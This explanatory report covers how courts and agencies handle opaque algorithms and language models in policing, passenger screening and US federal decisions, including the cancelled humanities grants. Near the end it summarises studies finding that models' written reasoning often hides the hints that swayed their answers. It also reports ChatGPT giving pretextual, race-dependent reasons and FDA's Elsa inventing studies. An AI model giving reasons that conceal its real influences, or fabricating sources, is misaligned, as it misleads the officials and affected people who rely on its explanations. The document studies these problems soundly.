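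The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was disappointed that nobody had told it about the problem earlier and asked for "urgent clarity", according to DIGIT. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but that this was "more by luck than design".

### Testing software without opening it

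Like the benchmarking that Engstrom and colleagues propose, these tests required no access to the training data or the code. They are arguably a better check than the disclosure Jain wanted, since the balance of a training set does not determine whether error rates are equal. Explaining a single match afterwards would not have revealed the bias either, because it appears only across many searches. Buyers can also use the same test to compare rival products. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes how the laboratory used the test in 2026 on a live system from the company Corsight.

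The testers still needed some help from the vendor, NEC, which wrote a program that let them run thousands of searches at once. A vendor could make testing much harder by refusing to cooperate, unless its contract required it to help.

Counting mistakes does not reveal their cause, so the police can change the threshold or the supplier but cannot repair the fault themselves. The results also apply only to the version tested. Roberts told the court that NEC typically releases a new version of its algorithm every year, and each one could have a different pattern of errors. The results also depend on the test conditions. All five operations in 2022 took place on bright, sunny days, and the still photographs were generally good, whereas the police often search with images from CCTV or doorbell cameras. The laboratory left people of mixed ethnicity out of its comparisons to have larger numbers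 in the three main groups.

The Home Office relies on the officers who review the matches to stop the bias in the Cognitec software from affecting investigations, but neither study measured how many wrong matches these officers reject or whether they do equally well for every group. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine the use of the tool, and expected the inspection to begin by the end of March 2026.

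## Court limits on self-learning systems in Europe

South Wales Police lost in court because it had not checked whether its software was biased. Two other European courts have restricted officials' use of self-learning systems, which rewrite their own criteria. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that EU states may not use them to screen airline passengers. In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that police may use them only under special safeguards, and in some circumstances not at all. Both courts worried that nobody might be able to find out why a system had picked a particular person.

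### How EU states screen airline passengers

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the booking details of passengers on flights into and out of the EU to a national office called a passenger information unit. These details, known as passenger name records, include contact information, means of payment, baggage and who is travelling on the same booking. The units screen every passenger before arrival or departure, including those under no suspicion.

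A unit can compare the records with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also apply "pre-determined criteria", rules that describe a type of traveller. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, quotes the European Commission as saying that these criteria come from past investigations and intelligence and help identify people the police do not yet know. For example, a rule might pick out anyone who paid cash for a one-way ticket the day before departure on a route that smugglers use. Officials check each match by hand and send the ones they confirm to the police or another authority. In Belgium they have 24 hours to do so.

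The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the law in 2017, and the country's Constitutional Court referred the case to the CJEU. The CJEU upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) but interpreted it narrowly. For instance, a state may not screen all flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

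### Five wrong matches in six

The judges relied on a Commission document reporting that, in 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the matches found that at least five of every six people flagged had been wrongly identified. At most 17% of matches were therefore correct, close to the 15.4% for the imaginary regulator described earlier. The court noted that some error is inevitable because the screening uses unverified personal data and preset criteria.

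That figure is a poor result for the software but a fairly good one for its reviewers, who were clearly not accepting every match. It does not measure how many wrong matches they let through. Suppose the system produces 600 matches, and staff reject 500 and pass on 100. If they never reject a correct match and catch 95% of the wrong ones, about 26 of the 100 people they pass on are wrong matches. If they catch only 90%, the rejection rate is the same, but about 56 are wrong.

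The court acknowledged that the system could also miss people, but it cited no estimate of how many. It held that these errors did not make the screening unsuitable, because the system had already identified passengers who posed a risk. The screening's suitability depended mainly on whether the manual review worked.

States would find it hard to measure what the screening misses. After a passenger's initial assessment, officials may consult the record again only if new circumstances justify it. A random check, similar to the IRS's research audits, of passengers the system did not flag would probably not meet that condition.

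### The bar on self-learning criteria

The directive requires criteria to be "pre-determined". The judges held that this rules out machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, especially the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. They also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, a reviewer cannot properly check it and a passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court, for example as discriminatory.

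Under the cash-ticket rule, a reviewer could find that the airline had recorded the payment wrongly and drop the match. A system that had updated itself for a year might match passengers on a combination of seat, baggage and booking agent that no official had chosen, and the reviewer would not know which detail to check.

The court's wording and its reasoning do not cover quite the same tools.

| | Staff can follow the criteria | Nobody can follow the criteria |
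|---|---|---|
| The system changes them without review | Barred by the wording, though opacity is not a problem | Barred by both |
| Staff approve every change | Allowed | Apparently allowed by the wording, but the concern about opacity applies in full |

The hard case, at the bottom right, would include a random forest that engineers train once on past cases and then leave unchanged. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, treats the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria, a limit that could cover such a model. A state that relied on the narrower wording would still have to satisfy the court's other requirements, and its officials could hardly do that with a match nobody can explain.

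### What officials and passengers must be able to know

The criteria must target people whom officials could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. They cannot use race, religion, political opinion or health, even indirectly, and they must take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt. In the cash-ticket example, a fact pointing towards innocence might be that the passenger was travelling with a school group. Officials must also update the criteria regularly to reduce wrong matches.

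Each unit needs objective standards for reviewing matches, so that staff judge similar cases alike. Reviewers must drop a match if it does not support a reasonable suspicion or if they think the result is discriminatory, and they must document their work. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the authority that receives the case must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

The judges allowed an authority to withhold the criteria from a passenger while it is making its decision, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the passenger sues, the judges hearing the case must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must also be able to examine both, unless this would threaten state security. In the SyRI case, the Dutch state had refused to show even the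 judges its risk model. The CJEU took a similar line on private companies in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which entitles a customer to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge an automated credit decision.

### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

Hesse bought the Gotham software from the US company Palantir in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The software links information that the state's police used to keep in separate systems, including criminal records, case files and data from seized phones, so that officers can search for connections between people, places and objects. The state government argued that police could miss signs of serious crimes without it, and cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which had exposed poor information sharing.

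By December 2022, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of those cases they were trying to prevent possible future crimes, and in the rest they were responding to a danger. Hamburg passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's in 2019 but had not used it.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil rights organisation, helped bring complaints against both laws. It describes the cases in *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse* and *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

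The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* judgment (2023) concerns the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data. The judges held that the analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose data the police include, even if the police obtained the data lawfully. Combining records can produce new information about a person and come close to a full profile. It can also draw in victims and witnesses. For example, a woman who reports a burglary might leave her phone number with the police, who later find the same number on a suspected drug dealer's phone. If the dealer is also her plumber, the software would correctly link them, but the link would be irrelevant to the drug investigation.

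The judges accepted that the police may use such software in principle. But the more data it includes and the more powerful its methods, the stronger the justification must be. If the interference is serious, police need specific facts that indicate a danger to something as important as life or liberty. Both laws let police use nearly any data and any method without such a danger. The court struck down Hamburg's rule and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own, with strict conditions in the meantime. The parts of the laws that allowed analysis to avert a danger remained in force.

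### Self-learning systems, private software and oversight

Hesse's software did not use AI, according to bidt's *artificial intelligence in court*, but the law's wording would have allowed it, so the judges considered AI when they set their standards. They reasoned that a self-learning system can apply profiles that police officers have developed from experience, refine them, or create new ones. This can make it useful, but as it moves further from its original programming, officials may lose the ability to check its conclusions. The judges cited the CJEU on this point and warned that state oversight could become impossible.

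Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allows police to use self-learning systems if special procedural safeguards compensate for the loss of scrutiny. But a law that lets police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly exclude such systems. It is not enough for the police to switch off the self-learning functions themselves. A German law could therefore allow a self-learning system to help avert a specific attack, whereas a passenger information unit may never use one that changes its own criteria without review.

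The German judges also recognised that a program with fixed rules can be too complex for either the officers who use it or the people it affects to scrutinise, a case the CJEU's wording seems to omit. A legislature that allows complex data matching has to provide safeguards for such programs too.

The judges were concerned that outsiders could manipulate software from private companies or foreign states, or gain access to data, without the police noticing. They did not forbid police from buying such software. According to euro security (2023), Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised after the ruling to create a new legal basis for his state's analysis system and to report to parliament on a source-code review by the Fraunhofer Institute SIT. Such a review can look for hidden access, but a program that passes it can still mislead officers if the police records contain mistakes.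 Each new version would also need a new review.

People rarely discover that the police have analysed their data, so few can go to court, and judges get little chance to clarify the rules. To compensate, the court required authorities to publish their general criteria and police officers to explain in writing, in each case, why they need particular data. Data protection officers can then check a random selection of cases. An official who read five explanations a day for 220 working days would cover about 8% of Hesse's 14,000 annual cases. That would be enough to spot police officers who regularly use the software without good reason. To find false connections, the official would also have to compare the results with the original records.

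The judges added that the law may need to require the state to monitor the performance of complex software over time. They did not specify what this should involve, because the complainants had not properly challenged the procedural safeguards.

### German police laws since 2023

When North Rhine-Westphalia first gave its police a legal basis for data analysis in 2022, supporters argued that the intrusion was minor because the software did not use AI. The state has since changed the law to allow self-learning systems and AI training, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik. Bettina Gayk, the state's data protection commissioner, doubts that the new law is constitutional and says that the legislature ignored her objections. The law would clearly conflict with the 2023 judgment if it let police use self-learning systems without an identifiable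 danger. Otherwise, its validity would depend on its safeguards.

In April 2026 Germany's federal cabinet approved bills to let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police analyse large amounts of data with AI and train their own systems on police records, according to *Palantir in fünf Bundesländern* (2026) in the trade magazine Dr. Web. Critics object that the bills do not require a person to check the results. Rohrbach (2026) also argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills leave questions about human control, discrimination and legal remedies unanswered. If the critics are right, the BKA would not have to have staff review the results when it analysed its own records, although staff at Germany's passenger information unit, which it runs, must review every match.

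*KI für alle* (Jennissen, 2026), an article in a civil liberties journal, identifies four AI-related powers that appear in most recent German police laws and bills. One is automated data analysis, and another is software that scans camera footage for suspicious movements such as punches and kicks. In a long-running project in Mannheim and Hamburg, police judged only 11 of more than 1,400 alerts relevant, and those led to one criminal case. Officers look at the footage before sending anyone, so a false alert may take them only a moment. But the numbers undermine the hope that the system will save staff time, and they do not show how many fights it missed. Baden-Württemberg's government still wants to extend the project to other cities.

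Legal scholars have criticised the new data analysis laws on other grounds. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the options the court gave them for limiting the intrusion, such as restricting which data police may include. In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, Botta (2026) objects that police combine the data permanently before anyone runs a search, and that the laws set no limits on how long they may keep it. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) notes that these tools usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight, but considers many of the constitutional limits unsettled.

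Police in four German states were using Palantir software in 2026, according to *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), an interview with the GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz. The GFF has brought several more constitutional complaints against state police laws. Dr. Web reports that the complaint against Bavaria's rules has been pending since 2025.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Both courts asked how officials could control an opaque system. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that they often do not need an opaque system.

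Many people assume that a model has to be complex to be accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data organised into meaningful categories such as age, income and previous convictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company keeps its formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues trained a model on data from Florida that predicts a new arrest within two years if a person meets any of these conditions:

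- they are a man aged 18 to 20;
- they are aged 21 to 23 and have two or three previous offences;
- they have more than three previous offences.

This model was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can apply it by hand, see that it uses sex and age, and object to that. Rudin suggests that many models often fit the same data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. She accepts that finding a simple one can take more computing and expertise than training an opaque model.

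She also argues that after-the-fact explanations cannot solve the problem. An explanation that always agreed with the original model could replace it, and one that sometimes disagrees is sometimes wrong. High overall agreement offers little reassurance when flags are rare. If a model flags 600 of 100,000 passengers, an explanation that predicts no flags would agree with it 99.4% of the time but be wrong about all 600 people who need an explanation.

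Her proposed rule would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. Agencies could easily adopt the milder version when they buy software, since it requires comparing the models on the same cases rather than access to the vendor's code.

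### Accuracy and testing as a reply

Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. If he is right, insisting on a readable model can harm innocent people. For the regulator with 990,000 law-abiding firms, a readable model that wrongly flags 5% of them would flag 9,900 more than an opaque model that wrongly flags 4%.

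Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, with good reason, because it reliably relieved pain. London thinks regulators should require evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use, instead of requiring that people understand it. British tests of police facial recognition follow the same logic.

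The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of data. Rudin's case is strongest for bookings, tax returns and benefit claims, where each item already has a meaning. It is weaker for photographs, since nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises faces well. A face match is also easier to check without understanding the software, because an officer can compare the two pictures.

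Testing requires cases in which the testers know the right answer. The facial recognition testers knew it because they had recruited the participants. Passenger screening is much harder to test. If one passenger in a million were a terrorist, a random sample of 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none, and officials might not recognise one who was included. A doctor can ask every patient whether the pain has gone, but officials can count only the wrong matches, not the people the system misses.

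A test applies only to the version tested, so testing cannot justify a system that keeps changing without review. Someone who rejects Rudin's argument could therefore still support the CJEU's bar on such systems.

### What the courts decided and left open

| Point in the debate | CJEU, passenger screening | Federal Constitutional Court, police data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and affected people need to understand a result | An additional reason for the bar, which rests on the directive's word "pre-determined" | Main reason for requiring safeguards |
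| Fixed programs can be opaque too | Not covered by the wording of the bar | Recognised, with a duty to provide safeguards |
| Opaque models may be more accurate | Not weighed | Mentioned the advantages of self-learning systems but did not compare accuracy |
| Tests can make up for a lack of understanding | Required criteria to be updated to reduce wrong matches, but did not treat this as a substitute | Suggested that the state may have to monitor performance, but left the details open |

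Both courts share Rudin's concern that people must be able to find and contest errors, but neither adopted her claim that simple models are usually as accurate as complex ones. The CJEU did not need that claim, because the directive already required preset criteria. The German court set limits and let legislators choose the model within them.

This leaves it unclear whether authorities could lawfully use an opaque model that does not change and has passed independent tests. In passenger screening, the model would probably fail the court's requirements on review and legal remedies, because a reviewer could not learn from good test results why it had picked a particular traveller. In German policing, it might be lawful if there were an identifiable danger and strong enough safeguards. The 2023 judgment left open how strong those safeguards must be, and laws such as North Rhine-Westphalia's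 may force the German court to decide.

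## Language models in US federal agencies

Unlike the systems that worried the European courts, a language model gives officials a reason whenever they ask for one. Some US officials have acted on such reasons without checking them. In one such case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon held in May 2026 that the government had acted unlawfully when it cancelled more than 1,400 research grants, many of which it had classified with ChatGPT.

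### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds scholarship, museums and archives. Early in 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated their grants as high, medium or low for links to DEI, or as "N/A" if they found none. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, then took over. Neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before.

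Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He required a yes or no followed by an explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
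|---|---|
| Study of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
| Edition of surviving laws from classical Rome | It adds to understanding of Roman history and law |
| Whaling museum's new pavilion | The visitor experience would be "inclusive" |
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873 | The event affected Black civil rights |
| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | They recognise the veterans' contributions |

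The first two reasons have no visible connection to DEI, the third depends on a single word in the description, and the last two depend on the race of the people the project was about. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred what its users wanted and supplied it. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation, since almost any humanities project relates to identity or culture "at all".

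Running a second check on cases that reviewers have cleared can be a good idea, and the IRS does something similar when it audits returns that its tools would have passed over. But the second check has to be better than the first. Fox instead replaced the judgement of staff who knew the grants with a question about a summary, and the question's terms were undefined.

### What the officials checked

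Fox and Cavanaugh read the descriptions in the spreadsheet but not the grant applications or the reviews by NEH's experts. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one case in which he had reviewed an answer, disagreed with it and kept the grant. He copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets that officials used to choose which grants to end.

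Nobody had told Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he could see that some were weak and asked DOGE to spare those grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald had already conceded in an email that the decision was theirs, and DOGE staff added his typed signature to the cancellation letters. The one person who tried to review the output therefore lacked both the relevant information and the power to change the result, which Sterz and colleagues include among their conditions for effective oversight.

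One version of the letter told grantees that their grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had checked whether they had complied.

DOGE may have used ChatGPT more to justify cancelling grants than to choose which ones to cancel. Its lists marked about 1,477 grants (about 97%) for cancellation and spared about 40. McMahon counted 1,057 that officials had cancelled for a supposed link to DEI. The other 420 or so were cancelled without that label, and she found that DOGE had also targeted grants because the Biden administration had awarded them.

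### Why the classifications were the government's own

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files invented case citations and blames the chatbot. She held that AI-generated classifications are the government's own under the Constitution when the government makes them part of an official action.

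She ruled against the government on three grounds. It had violated the First Amendment by penalising grantees for the viewpoints it saw in their work and for their association with the previous administration. It had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by sorting grants by race, religion, sex and other protected traits. And DOGE had cancelled the grants without authority from Congress. The Miami Herald reported that she permanently barred the cancellations. According to KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, it was not immediately clear whether the government would appeal.

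The government would probably have lost even without ChatGPT. DOGE would still have lacked authority if Fox had read every application himself, and he had also searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "immigrants". But using ChatGPT changed the evidence, because anyone could read the question and the answers even though nobody could trace the model's calculations. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer who writes on AI and administrative law, points out that this exchange made the discriminatory motive plain, and that such direct proof is extremely rare.

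The plaintiffs had to litigate to get that record. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full basis for the decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ruled that this set was incomplete, the government produced about 3,700 more.

### What carries over to enforcement

Ending a grant differs from enforcement because the government does not have to accuse the recipient of breaking the law. The ruling's grounds about authority and viewpoint may rarely matter to a tax office or a securities regulator, which has clear powers and usually pursues conduct rather than ideas. Its reasoning about responsibility applies more widely. If a benefit agency accepted a model's labeling of a claimant as a fraudster, and that label depended on the claimant's ethnicity, the agency could hardly defend itself by saying that the vendor's model had chosen the label. The ruling comes from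 a single trial court, so other judges need not follow it.

Such a case would be harder to bring over the choice of whom to investigate. Courts generally do not review that choice, although the Constitution forbids officials to base it on race. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who allege racially selective prosecution can obtain the government's files only after producing some evidence that it did not prosecute similar people of other races. The humanities grantees knew that they had lost their money and could share information with one another, but a firm picked for inspection does not know which firms a model passed over.

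### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food, medicines and medical devices, launched a language-model assistant called Elsa for its staff in June 2025. Elsa runs in a secure government cloud, and the FDA said that the model did not learn from data that companies submit. The agency listed uses such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and writing code, and said it was already using Elsa to identify high-priority targets for inspection.

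That last use is enforcement work, but the announcement did not explain how Elsa would do it. The FDA already had a model that ranks drug factories by risk. Congress has listed the factors the agency must consider, including a site's compliance record, its recalls, the risk of the drugs it makes and the time since its last inspection. An official can check a ranking against those factors. If a language model reads old inspection reports and lists 20 factories to inspect, an official who sees only the list cannot tell whether the model gave weight to the inspector's tone or the length of a report.

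In July 2025 CNN reported that the FDA's AI tool Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real research, according to three agency employees. Staff also told CNN that Elsa was useful for meeting notes and summaries. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models can, and the commissioner, Marty Makary, stressed that staff did not have to use it. The employees' accounts are anonymous and give no error rate, so they show that Elsa made these errors but not how often.

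A reviewer can catch an invented study fairly easily by searching for the paper. But if a model used to choose factories for inspection misses a faulty one, the FDA is unlikely to find it unless it also inspects some factories the model did not choose.

In December 2025 the FDA gave its staff optional AI agents for tasks that included inspections and compliance, and said that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa. An agent can act on its own summary of a file, so a mistake in the summary can affect later steps before anyone reads it.

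### SweetREX and the repeal of rules

Other officials have used language models to decide which rules to abolish. In August 2025 *Wired* described SweetREX, a tool that DOGE associates at the Department of Housing and Urban Development developed and named after Christopher Sweet, a student who worked on it. It compares regulations with the statutes behind them, identifies sections the statutes do not require and helps draft their repeal. The *Washington Post* had reported in July on what appears to be the same project. A DOGE presentation set a target of abolishing about 100,000 federal rules, half the total, within the first year of Trump's term. The White House said the work was at an early stage and that it had approved no single plan.

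According to the *Post*, the housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. If a lawyer needed two hours to compare one section with the statute, checking them all would take 2,166 hours, or about 27 lawyers working full time for two weeks. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had made several mistakes, including wrongly concluding that a regulation's wording went beyond the law.

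A person can catch that kind of mistake by reading the regulation and the statute side by side, which makes the task better suited to a language model than ranking factories. But the speed is a problem if it leaves officials no time to make that comparison. Ascher thinks language models can help officials review research, find weaknesses in a draft and set out competing views, but that agencies should use them only where an accountable official can meaningfully check the result. By that standard, a tool that saves time by making the check impossible is unsuitable, even if its drafts are good.

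Public comments raise a similar problem. Agencies must invite them on most proposed rules, and a controversial proposal can attract hundreds of thousands. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort them by hand. He said software now does this quickly and "rather effectively". Another speaker, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned that officials could just as easily tell a model to discard every comment that mentions race.

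Even a sorting tool that isn't deceptive could discard important comments. Suppose 200 of 700,000 comments contain important new evidence and the tool files ten of them as duplicates. Staff who reread 1,000 discarded comments at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten. Random checks are good at catching common errors but usually miss very rare ones, so staff would do better to search the discarded comments for attachments, data and technical terms.

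### What the Administrative Procedure Act requires

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic procedure for federal agencies and allows courts to strike down decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the road safety agency had repealed a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it thought drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

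An agency needs a reason to abolish a rule as well as to make one. It must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. It may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignore an important part of the problem, or give an explanation that contradicts the evidence. SweetREX looks for sections that statutes do not require, but the lack of a requirement does not by itself explain why the country would be better off without them.

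A court judges an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. The judges look at everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, which is why McMahon demanded the missing documents. The reason must also be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the official explanation, that the answers would help enforce voting rights, was contrived. These requirements are stricter than the EU's test for an antitrust inspection, which requires only a plausible suspicion, because they apply to a final decision.

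Suppose an agency restricts a chemical after a language model searches 300 papers and identifies 40 that found harm. If staff read those 40 papers and base the restriction on them, it hardly matters how the model found them. If the agency only reports the model's conclusion, it has to defend that conclusion, which it could do by citing the reasons the model gave or evidence that the model is usually right.

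McMahon did not decide whether the grant cancellations were arbitrary under the Act. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. Her ruling is therefore weak evidence of how judges will treat a decision that rests on a language model when the agency has the power to make that decision and no constitutional right is at stake.

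### Whether a model's stated reason is its real reason

Fox asked ChatGPT to answer yes or no and then explain, so the explanation could not have shaped the answer. Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could in principle show how they reached their answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen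 an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

Another team, led by Iván Arcuschin, tested models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two things swapped. Some models answered yes to both questions and justified each answer by changing the facts or the standard. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

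Companies have since replaced the models used in these studies, and the second study suggests that better models contradict themselves much less. In 2025, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, also found that a model's written reasoning was far more revealing when the model could not use the hint without working through it in writing. This is some reassurance about long calculations, but little about short judgements that need no written steps, such as whether a grant relates to DEI or a complaint is serious.

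Two of the humanities grants show the difficulty. ChatGPT linked discussions about Chinese American veterans to DEI. It did not link a reading programme for veterans in West Texas to DEI, on the ground that "this initiative focuses on veterans". Both projects focused on veterans, so the stated reason cannot explain the difference, which McMahon attributed to race.

Two grants are weak evidence because their descriptions also differed in other ways, but an agency could run a proper test at almost no cost. It could replace "Chinese American" with "West Texan" in 200 descriptions, change nothing else, and count how many of the model's answers changed. Staff would also need to submit the original descriptions twice, because a few answers might change by chance. If 30 answers changed with the swap and only two without it, the group's name was affecting the results, whatever reasons the model gave.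 The test needs no help from the vendor, but it finds only the influences that someone thinks to look for.

### Can proof of accuracy replace reasons?

Coglianese and David Lehr gave the best-known defence of opaque tools before chatbots existed, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They argue that the law mostly requires agencies to give adequate reasons, not to make everything visible. In their view, an agency can explain what it designed a tool to predict, why that goal is lawful, how it tested the tool and how it made sure that staff used it properly, without having to explain every score. Judges have long been reluctant to second-guess agencies on technical questions, and Coglianese and Lehr expect them to treat machine learning the same way.

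They argue that the agency relies on a risk score because the score has predicted violations well, just as doctors prescribed aspirin because it worked. This argument does not depend on the model's account of itself, so the studies of stated reasoning do not undermine it.

The defence does require a standard to test the tool against. An audit can show whether an IRS model was right about unpaid tax, but nobody could have measured ChatGPT's accuracy on the grants, since Fox had not said what counted as DEI. The tools that Coglianese and Lehr had in mind also have goals that their designers state mathematically. An official using a chatbot has only the wording of the question, and two words can change the result for hundreds of people, as "at all" did.

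Lauren McFerran, executive director of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, expects agencies that use AI heavily to have more trouble in court, according to Government Executive. Judges look for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision, and she doubts that an agency can show one if nobody knows what steps the system took. She describes advanced systems as learning from their own processes. Most language models do not do this after release, but her point about unknown steps applies to them as well.

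In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Arvind Salem argues that an agency cannot know which factors shaped a model's output, so it cannot know whether it has relied on one that Congress ruled out. Vendors' licences often keep the training data secret, and that data may include racist posts from social media. If a model has learned from such posts, Salem argues, an agency that uses it has in some respect considered race.

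That would condemn nearly every use of a language model, including uses where race makes no difference to the answer. It is better to ask whether a factor affects the output, which the swapping test can show, than whether it appeared in the training data. Salem anticipates a related objection, that judges cannot see inside officials' heads either and police the procedure instead. He replies that judges accept this because there is no alternative to human officials, whereas agencies can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath and have legal protection if they report wrongdoing. The reply is persuasive where a model replaces an official's judgement, but less so where it replaces a cruder tool, such as Fox's list of search words.

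### Whether the law rewards opacity

In the Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, Wendy Wagner and Martin Murillo argue that in some areas administrative law "tacitly rewards" agencies for tools that are opaque and potentially biased. They worry more that courts will allow opaque tools than that courts will strike them down. They focus on environmental and public health rules, where agencies have relied on complicated computer models for decades, and see AI as a harder version of the problem those models already pose.

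They say an accountable agency would state a tool's purpose before building it, publish the code and data where possible, and explain the limits of the training data and the range of questions the tool can answer. It would also commit in advance to a way of evaluating the tool, and record who built it and what conflicts of interest they had.

The law gives an agency little reason to explain its assumptions in plain language. After making a proposal, the agency has to answer the objections people raise, and those objections largely determine what a court will later examine. Explaining 30 assumptions plainly gives opponents 30 things to object to. If the agency instead publishes thousands of lines of code, it has technically disclosed everything, but only rich companies can afford experts to find the weak points, and residents near a polluting factory may find nothing they can challenge.

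The cancelled grants show that hiding a tool can also backfire. McMahon became suspicious because the 27 documents did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants, and the later disclosures made the government's position much worse. An agency that submitted a well-written justification without mentioning the model behind it might have aroused no suspicion. The incentive that Wagner and Murillo describe would be strongest in that situation, since a language model can write the justification too.

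### Caputo's proposed settlement

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo of Johns Hopkins University proposes changing what courts ask of agencies. He argues that governing new technology requires expertise, but expertise makes decisions hard for outsiders to follow. He traces this trap to the first modern federal regulator, the railway commission of 1887. Congress and the courts have responded by demanding more records and procedure, which have also become hard to follow. In one recent case, the government spent three years, received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation to change a single limit on air pollution.

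Caputo thinks AI could ease the problem if judges and the public used it to question long records while agencies used it to do their work. He proposes three legal changes. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 federal inventory, including 445 labeled "high-impact", which carry extra duties under White House rules.

| Proposal | What it would require | How it would apply to the cancelled grants |
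|---|---|---|
| Model and system dossier | A record of each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, as part of the official record | The court would have learned about ChatGPT at the start |
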